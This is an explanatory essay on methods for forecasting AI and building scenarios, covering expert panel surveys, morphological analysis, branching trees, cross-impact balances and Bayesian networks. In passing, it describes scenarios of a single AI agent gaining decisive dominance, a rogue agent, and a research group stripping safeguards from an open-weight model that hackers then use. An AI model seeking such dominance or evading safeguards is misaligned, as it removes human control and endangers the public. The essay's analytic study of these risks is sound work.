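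An early result shows how easily a panel's estimate can be misread. The institute described three futures for 2030, with slow, moderate and rapid AI progress, and the experts estimated what share of the panel would say in 2030 that the world most resembled the rapid one. The average estimate was 23%, which the institute first reported as the chance that the average expert gave the rapid scenario. Comments under *Introducing LEAP* (2025) record that it corrected the report after readers pointed out the mistake. The two quantities can be very different. If every expert were certain that exactly 23% of the panel would choose "rapid", they would all give a zero chance that most of the panel would choose it.

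The definition of AGI in the eighth wave, from April and May 2026, combines several conditions. The system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must also be commercially available and cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour, and most of the panel must agree that such a system exists. A model that met the skill standard but was used only by its developer would not count as AGI.

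The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the median expert's date for AGI as 2050, assuming that AGI arrives before 2100. The median expert thought there was an 80% chance of that, so the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is half of 80%, or roughly 40%. On the same assumption, the experts put the chance of arrival by 2065 at 75%, so the overall probability passes 50% at around 2057 rather than in 2050.

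AI progress may already have outpaced some of these forecasts. The median expert expected an AI model to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2030, and superforecasters expected it by 2028. Before the survey closed, METR measured an 80% time horizon of three hours and six minutes for Anthropic's Mythos. If the 80% horizon has since doubled every 3.6 months, the rate METR reported in November, it would have passed eight hours about five months after that measurement. This estimate is rough because the November rate is for the 50% horizon and is based partly on different tasks.

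The experts' average forecast of AI's historical importance in 2040 also rose slightly in nine months, from 7.86 to 8.06 on a ten-point scale. Electricity is an 8 on that scale and agriculture is a 9.

### What forecasters expect if progress is rapid

The ninth wave, from May and June 2026, asked for conditional forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the median expert's probability of a catastrophe caused by AI, in which more than 10% of the world's population dies within five years:

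| Catastrophe by | If progress to 2030 is slow | If progress to 2030 is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The experts also expected rapid progress to raise the cybercrime losses Americans report to the FBI in 2031 from $46 billion to $70 billion. They gave a roughly 25% chance that two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies would become authoritarian by 2040 if progress was rapid.

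Asking about the same outcome under two scenarios is clearly better than asking about it once, but each scenario still combines several features. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best people at both cognitive and physical tasks. An AI that does brilliant mathematics but can't repair a boiler falls somewhere between the two, as does one that writes excellent software but has poor judgment about research, which is close to how models looked in late 2026. The scenarios also combine how capable AI becomes with how soon it gets there. Forecasters wrote that rapid progress is dangerous because it leaves society less time to adapt, so they might consider the same capabilities much safer if they arrived in 2045.

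The short descriptions don't specify whether the AI has goals of its own, acts without approval or consists of one system or many, so each forecaster has to assume an answer. One person may answer 10% while imagining a single rogue agent, and another may answer 10% while imagining terrorists with a powerful tool, but these risks would need different precautions. The institute could test whether such assumptions affect the forecasts by splitting the rapid scenario into two versions with the same capabilities and including autonomous agents in only one.

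The earlier 23% is an expected share of the panel, not the probability of rapid progress, so it can't be combined with the 10% to get an overall risk. Calculating that risk with the law of total probability would also require a figure for moderate progress. If rapid and slow progress each had a 25% chance, and moderate progress had a 50% chance and a 5% risk, the overall risk by 2100 would be 5.5%. Those added numbers are invented, and others could give any result between 2% and 10%, as long as the moderate risk lies between the other two.

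Exact conditions can also leave out events that seem relevant. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The June order that forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, issued two days after the survey closed, didn't count because Anthropic had already released them.

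*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* compares forecasts by academic economists, employees of AI companies, policy researchers, accurate forecasters and the public. The median person in every group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030, but annual growth of only 2.5% in the American economy. Government agencies and private-sector forecasters typically predict 2.0% for the medium run and 1.7% for the long run. If AI came to surpass people at many cognitive and physical tasks, the experts expected annual growth of about 4% and a fall in the share of adults working or looking for work from 62% to 55% by 2050. After 25 years, an economy growing at 4% a year would be about 44% larger than one growing at 2.5%.

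Morningstar's *AI Isn’t the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect* reports that the survey covered about 560 people between October 2025 and February 2026, and that 61% of the economists expected moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030. So these forecasters didn't simply assume that greater capability would transform the economy.

They may have had good reasons, such as how slowly hospitals and courts adopt new technology. But they may also have failed to imagine the rapid scenario fully, which is the mistake that critics of multi-stage estimates describe. An economist who normally expects 2% growth could easily consider 4% dramatic, regardless of what robots can do in the scenario. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by asking which industries would hold growth back and by how much. Forecasters with a real bottleneck in mind should be able to name it, and their figures for the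 separate industries should add up to about 4%.

### When the definition changes the advice

Dates for AGI vary widely from one definition to another:

| Forecast | What has to happen | Date of a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, a forecasting platform (early 2026) | An AI meets the platform's criteria, which are easier than many definitions | About 2033 |
| Grace and colleagues (2023) | Machines could do every task better and more cheaply | 2047 |
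| LEAP experts (spring 2026) | A system on sale outperforms most professionals at affordable cost, and most of the panel agrees | About 2057 |
| Grace and colleagues (2023) | Machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply | 2116 |

Definitions don't explain all of this, since different people answered at different times. In 2026 the LEAP experts gave a later date than the researchers had given in 2023 for what looks like a harder task, even though AI had improved enormously in between. The requirement that most of the panel agree may explain some of that, and so may the inclusion of economists and policy specialists among the LEAP experts.

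The choice of definition also affects what people want governments to do. Sarma and colleagues report that in wargames held in 2024, participants' policy recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how soon they expected it. These two causes are hard to separate, because a definition that is easier to meet also implies an earlier arrival date.

Officials could agree on every fact and forecast and still disagree about policy because they mean different things by AGI. An official who thinks of AGI as software that does most paid work will probably ask about retraining and taxes, and can wait for signs in the labour market. One who thinks of it as a system that pursues its own goals will ask about security at the laboratories, and waiting for the same signs could be disastrous. Organisers of future exercises could give every team the same written description of the system's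 capabilities, degree of autonomy and arrival date, then change one item at a time and see which recommendations change.

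## Building scenarios from combinations of features

To change one item in a scenario at a time, organisers need a list of the items and the values each could take. In morphological analysis, the analyst makes such a list, forms every combination of values and removes the inconsistent ones. A single-path story such as *AI 2027* instead explores one combination in depth. The astronomer Fritz Zwicky developed morphological analysis in the 1940s and applied it to jet engines, and Tom Ritchey, a researcher in Sweden, later adapted it to policy problems with the help of software.

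### Thirty-six combinations and two exclusions

An invented example uses four features:

| Feature | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Capability | Narrow, general |
| Agency | Tool, agent |
| Structure | One system, a few, many |
| Who gains most | Developers, users, nobody much |

These give 2 × 2 × 3 × 3 = 36 combinations. One is the familiar story of a single, general agent that enriches its developer. Another has many general tools whose users gain most, which is close to Drexler's services.

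Analysts usually look for pairs of values that can't occur together, because one such pair rules out every combination that contains it. Suppose "one system" means that a single AI with one set of goals does most of the work done by AI worldwide. An analyst might then rule out pairing "narrow" with "one system", since no narrow system could do so many kinds of work. That removes six combinations. The analyst might also rule out pairing "one system" with gains mainly to users, because a developer without rivals can charge almost as much as its product is worth. That rules out four combinations, but two of those were already excluded, so 28 remain.

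Ritchey distinguishes pairs that contradict each other by definition from pairs that are only implausible or undesirable. Neither of these exclusions follows from a definition. If governments banned general AI after an accident and kept one narrow system to run the electricity grid, most of the remaining AI work could be of a single kind. The second exclusion doesn't hold by definition because the number of systems doesn't determine who owns them or who sets the price. A government could run the only system as a public service, or a regulator could cap its charges, as some regulators do for water companies.

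The second exclusion therefore reintroduces a bundled assumption. Only four of the 28 remaining combinations have a single system, and users aren't the main winners in any of them. This pattern comes from the analyst's own rule, but someone who studied the 28 might take it as evidence that the public benefits only if there are several systems, and recommend breaking up any single one.

Counting combinations doesn't give probabilities either. Four of the 28 combinations, or 14%, have one system. If the analyst splits "many" into "many copies of one model" and "many different models", the total rises to 40 and the share with one system falls to 10%, although nothing about the world has changed.

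### How one think tank reduced 512 futures to five

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), the think tank behind The Plateau, used this method to build its AI scenarios. CFG began with 25 yes-or-no features that could affect major policy decisions, then kept the nine that seemed most independent of each other. This made the method usable, because nine features give 512 combinations, which someone could read in a long working day at one minute each, while 25 give more than 33 million.

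Two of the nine features separate assumptions that scenarios often combine. "Economically useful agents" means that AI can reliably carry out common office tasks of more than five steps. "Automated AI R&D" means that AI agents could make the whole research process at least three times as fast, whether or not anyone uses them for it. A scenario can therefore include good office agents without automated research, or agents that could automate research but that their developer holds back.

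CFG then removed combinations that it considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy. It gives reasons for four of these exclusions:

| Combination removed | CFG's reason | What the exclusion takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| A US–China arms race without automated research | AI wouldn't become a high enough security priority | Governments won't race in anticipation |
| No automated research and no reliable way to align very capable AI | AI would be less capable and agentic, so alignment would matter less | Dangerous agents require automated research |
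| A clear front-runner, a narrow US lead over China and no treaty | The two leads contradict each other | The front-runner is American |
| Powerful open-weight models without large-scale misuse | Futures with misuse are more useful to policymakers | Nothing about likelihood, as CFG acknowledges |

The third exclusion follows from the definitions only if the front-runner is American. A front-runner is at least a year ahead of every competitor, and a narrow US lead means that the best American developer is less than a year ahead of the best Chinese one. An American front-runner can't satisfy both conditions, but a Chinese one can, because the best American developer would then be behind. The exclusion therefore removes every future without a treaty in which a Chinese company leads by at least a year.

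Applied literally, these four rules leave 210 of the 512 combinations. Research is automated in half of the original combinations and in 80% of the remaining ones. As written, the second rule removes every future in which progress is slow and alignment is still unsolved, even though those conditions describe the present fairly well. CFG may have meant the rule only as a reason to ignore alignment when progress is slow.

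CFG grouped the remaining combinations into about ten stories and showed drafts to 20 outside experts, whose comments led it to separate at least one more bundle. The early drafts assumed that an arms race would lead to acute conflict, but reviewers argued that rival powers might settle into a long stand-off, so CFG wrote an ending for each outcome.

The five final scenarios are Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Takeoff, and each has two endings. CFG places them on two axes. One is whether a single actor or several competing ones control advanced AI. The other runs from "gradual" to "fast", and speed, autonomy, generality and automated research all rise together along it, although the original nine features had separated automated research from useful agents. If each of these four features can be low or high, there are 16 possible combinations, but the two ends of the axis describe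 only two. The axis leaves out, for example, rapid progress in general tools that wait for instructions.

The stories are more varied than the axis. In Big AI, highly capable agents still need human oversight. In Decentralised Mayhem, one ending of Plateau, a 2027 training run unexpectedly produces agents that can work reliably for long periods. Another company releases a similar model with open weights, a research group removes its safeguards, and hackers use it. A policymaker who reads only the summary of the axes would miss these cases.

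The choice of features also limits what a set of scenarios can reveal. None of CFG's nine features concerns who profits from AI, so excluding combinations of them could not have tested whether developers profit from more capable AI. CFG left out job losses because it saw them mainly as a result of AI autonomy. The British government's scenarios, which CFG says were also built using morphological analysis, treat jobs as a separate uncertainty. Reviewers don't necessarily correct for such choices, and some had their own scenarios. Kokotajlo and Lifland, who both worked on *AI 2027*, were among CFG's 20 experts, so any agreement between the two projects is not fully independent.

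### Asking the questions in order

A branching tree avoids hundreds of combinations because each answer determines which question comes next. In *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023, translated from his 2018 Japanese paper), Takahashi uses six possible limits on AI to sort the long-term future into four outcomes, whereas yes-or-no answers about all six would give 64 combinations.

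- *Upper bound*: AI stays below human level and never operates without human instructions.
- *Ecosystem*: many autonomous agents depend on each other, and people depend on them too heavily to switch them off, but no agent can become powerful enough to dominate.
- *Multipolar*: one agent could in principle dominate, but treaties or rivals prevent it.
- *Singleton*: one agent gains a decisive advantage over all the others.

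Limits on autonomy separate the first outcome from the second. Takahashi closely links autonomy to versatility, since a system must cope with unexpected situations before it can be left to work unsupervised. His upper-bound outcome therefore combines low capability with lack of autonomy, and the tree has no branch for an AI that surpasses people intellectually but acts only when asked. OpenAI's mathematics model, which mostly worked from one prompt per problem, is fairly close to that missing case. Takahashi also assumes that advanced autonomy, once it exists, will soon spread to almost every field because it is profitable, a claim Gwern argues for at length.

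The tree is more useful on the question of whether a single system could dominate. A small advantage in predicting what rivals will do may be worth little, because the work needed to solve many problems grows exponentially with their size. If looking one move further ahead doubles the work, an agent with a thousand times its rival's computing power can look only about ten moves further. Distance also limits how well copies of an AI can act as one. A signal travelling at the speed of light takes about 67 milliseconds to reach the other side of the Earth, so copies at opposite ends can't consult each other before making a split-second decision, though they could still follow a plan made in advance.

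Takahashi allows that chance could produce a singleton anyway, if an agent with a temporary lead made it permanent before the others caught up. But before the tree's first branch, he already assumes that inventions spread after a certain time and that imbalances of power even out, and both assumptions make a singleton less likely.

### Scoring how features support each other

Exclusions and branches treat the relation between two features as all or nothing. But having only one system may make it harder for users to benefit without making it impossible. Cross-impact balance analysis, which the social scientist Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle developed in 2001, lets experts record these differences of degree. *Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis* (Weimer-Jehle, 2009) explains that experts score how strongly each value of one feature promotes or hinders each value of another, usually from −3 to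 +3.

To test a scenario, the analyst takes each feature in turn and adds up the scores that the rest of the scenario gives to each of its possible values. The scenario is consistent if no alternative scores higher than the value it contains. For every feature j and every alternative value of j:

sum of scores for the chosen value of j ≥ sum of scores for the alternative

The scores in this small example are invented. They are based on the assumptions that competition pushes developers to build agents and lowers prices, that a developer without rivals is freer to keep people in charge, and that profits help a leader stay ahead. Whether the AI is a tool or an agent doesn't affect the other features here.

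| Influence of | Tool | Agent | One system | Many systems | Developer gains | Users gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One system | +1 | −1 | | | +3 | −3 |
| Many systems | −2 | +2 | | | −2 | +2 |
| Developer gains | 0 | 0 | +1 | −1 | | |
| Users gain | 0 | 0 | −1 | +1 | | |

The familiar bundle of a single agent that enriches its developer fails. Having one system gives "developer gains" +3, and the developer's gains give "one system" +1, so those two features support each other. But having one system also gives "tool" +1 and "agent" −1, so "tool" scores higher than "agent". Only two of the eight possible scenarios pass, one with many agents whose users gain and one with a single tool whose developer gains.

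Changing one judgment reverses the result for the bundle. If someone thinks a developer without rivals would prefer an agent, they can swap the +1 and the −1 in the first row, and then the single agent passes and the single tool fails. The table doesn't establish which view is right, but it shows which judgment the result depends on, so people can argue about that judgment directly.

Some features tend to occur together even without a direct link. Weimer-Jehle illustrates this with five acquaintances who can each approve of a statement, reject it or be indifferent. Of the 243 possible combinations, only two are consistent. In one, everybody is indifferent. In the other, Nancy and Max approve and the other three reject the statement. Tom and Ray don't influence each other directly, but they share an opinion in both combinations because their views depend on those of other people in the group.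 Agency and a single system could be connected in the same way, perhaps through competition. If so, an analyst who looked only for a direct link would wrongly separate them.

The method adds up influences one pair of features at a time, so it can miss effects that depend on a third feature. In CFG's third exclusion, for example, the effect of the first two features depends on whether there is a treaty. Ordinary pair scores can't represent that unless the analyst merges some of the features. The number of scores also grows quickly as features are added. CFG's nine yes-or-no features would need up to 288 scores, and few experts will have thought carefully about all of them.

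### When separating features goes too far

A list of features makes it easy to change one and leave the others alone. The resulting scenario can separate features that belong together, which is the opposite fault to a bundled assumption. In October 2024, Drexler published "Incoherent AI scenarios are a threat" in his essay series *AI Prospects*. He writes in the subtitle that strategies for a world with very capable AI need coherent scenarios, and that "incoherence could be lethal".

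In other essays in the series, Drexler explains how he thinks the parts connect. *Rethinking Our Options* describes how better robots lead to more demand, lower costs and more training data, which improve the robots again. In his account, AI also speeds up design and production, so new systems of every kind, from solar farms to weapons, arrive sooner. He argues that looking at these developments one at a time hides opportunities that are visible when they are considered together.

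The danger is clearest in military planning. Suppose a planner imagines that AI lets a rival build new weapons within months, but leaves defences, factories and inspection methods as they are today. The planner has changed one feature and kept three others that depend on it. In that scenario, winning the race may look like the only safe course. Drexler (2024), in *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation*, argues that the same ability to design and produce things quickly would also make it possible to build defences on a huge scale and to verify what other countries are doing.

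Motives may change along with capability. Drexler, in *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, considers a thousandfold increase in resources. If each doubling of wealth is worth the same to a country (logarithmic utility), that growth is worth almost 12 times as much as raising its share of the total from 50% to 90%. A scenario in which AI creates such abundance but governments still risk everything for a larger share needs a reason for their behavior. Fear of attack could be one, and Drexler accepts that abundance alone doesn't provide security.

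*How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, a sympathetic guide, makes a similar point about fiction. After learning how economies work, its author found much science fiction hollow because the worlds made too little sense beyond what the reader sees. The guide also lists questions that Drexler says little about, including which effects of AI will come first. That omission weakens Drexler's case against mixed scenarios. If new weapons arrive two years before the matching defences, the planner's supposedly incoherent world will exist for two years, and a war could start during that time. A version of cross-impact balances that covers several periods, as in *An approach to extend Cross-Impact Balance method in multiple timespans* (2023), suits this problem better than a single table of scores.

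Drexler's own sketch of a safe transition also bundles separate assumptions. In it, security establishments adopt defensive plans prepared in advance as pressure mounts, and urgency overcomes bureaucratic routine. AI could make the defences cheap without making governments act quickly, and Kapoor and colleagues expect institutions to be the slower part. Drexler starts from a good outcome and works backwards to what it would require. This can show that the outcome is coherent but not that it's likely, and he doesn't offer the sketch as a prediction.

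His position is largely consistent, even though he joins some features and separates others. He joins weapons to defences because the same design tools and factories could produce both, and he separates agency from intelligence because he thinks training can supply one without the other. Others can dispute either mechanism. In a cross-impact table, the first pair would have a strong positive score and the second a score near zero.

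### Adding probabilities

None of these methods estimates how likely a scenario is. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) classes scenario analysis as an auxiliary technique, outside the two main families of forecasting methods, statistical and judgmental. CFG considered assigning likelihoods to its scenarios but decided against it because it wanted policymakers to think about each future and the decisions that lead to it.

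Forecasters who want probabilities can assign one to each remaining combination. But if they also estimate the risk for each, the 28 combinations in the first example would need 55 separate figures, since the last probability follows from the other 27.

Cross-impact balances can give each scenario a weight, but this weight should not be read as a probability, because it depends on how the analyst resolves inconsistencies. The analyst starts from an inconsistent scenario, changes every feature that doesn't fit to its highest-scoring value, and repeats this until nothing changes. Weimer-Jehle calls the number of starting points that lead to a result its weight. With the original scores in the small example, two of the eight starting points lead to many agents whose users gain, two lead to a single tool, and four lead to an endless loop. If the analyst instead changes only the first feature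 that doesn't fit at each step, working from left to right, the loop disappears and each consistent scenario gets four starting points. The share of starting points that lead to many agents therefore rises from 25% to 50%, even though the experts' scores are the same.

Ross and Ross (2026), in *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, go further by running the process many times with random variation. Each run produces one path from 2025 to 2050, and together the runs show how well the consistent scenarios hold up when the world departs from the experts' scores. The runs also help when there are too many features to check every combination. The share of runs that end in a given scenario is a probability inside the model, and it's only as good as the scores and the assumed variation. Experts simulated by the same AI model may also share its mistakes.

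A Bayesian network also reduces the number of judgments, by linking each feature only to those that directly affect it. The full set of 36 combinations needs 35 probabilities. If agency and structure each depend only on capability, and gains depend only on structure, 13 are enough: one for capability, two for agency, four for structure and six for gains. But each missing link is an assumption. Leaving out the link between agency and gains, for example, means assuming that agents and tools are equally profitable for a given number of systems, which Gwern would dispute.

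*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies such a network to a set of cyberattack scenarios. The researchers first model the risk from each attack without AI, using data where they can, and then estimate how AI changes the individual factors. Both people and language models supply estimates through a Delphi process, in which participants usually see a summary of the group's answers and revise their own. Sampling repeatedly from the network lets the researchers estimate a range for the total risk and trace how much each factor contributes to the added harm and the uncertainty.

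Cyberattacks suit this approach because they happen often enough to provide a baseline. No comparable record exists for a single AI coming to dominate the others, so most figures in a network about that would be judgments. Forecasters could use conditional trees to find the features whose values would change their estimates, concentrate on those, and leave the rest of the grid without numbers.
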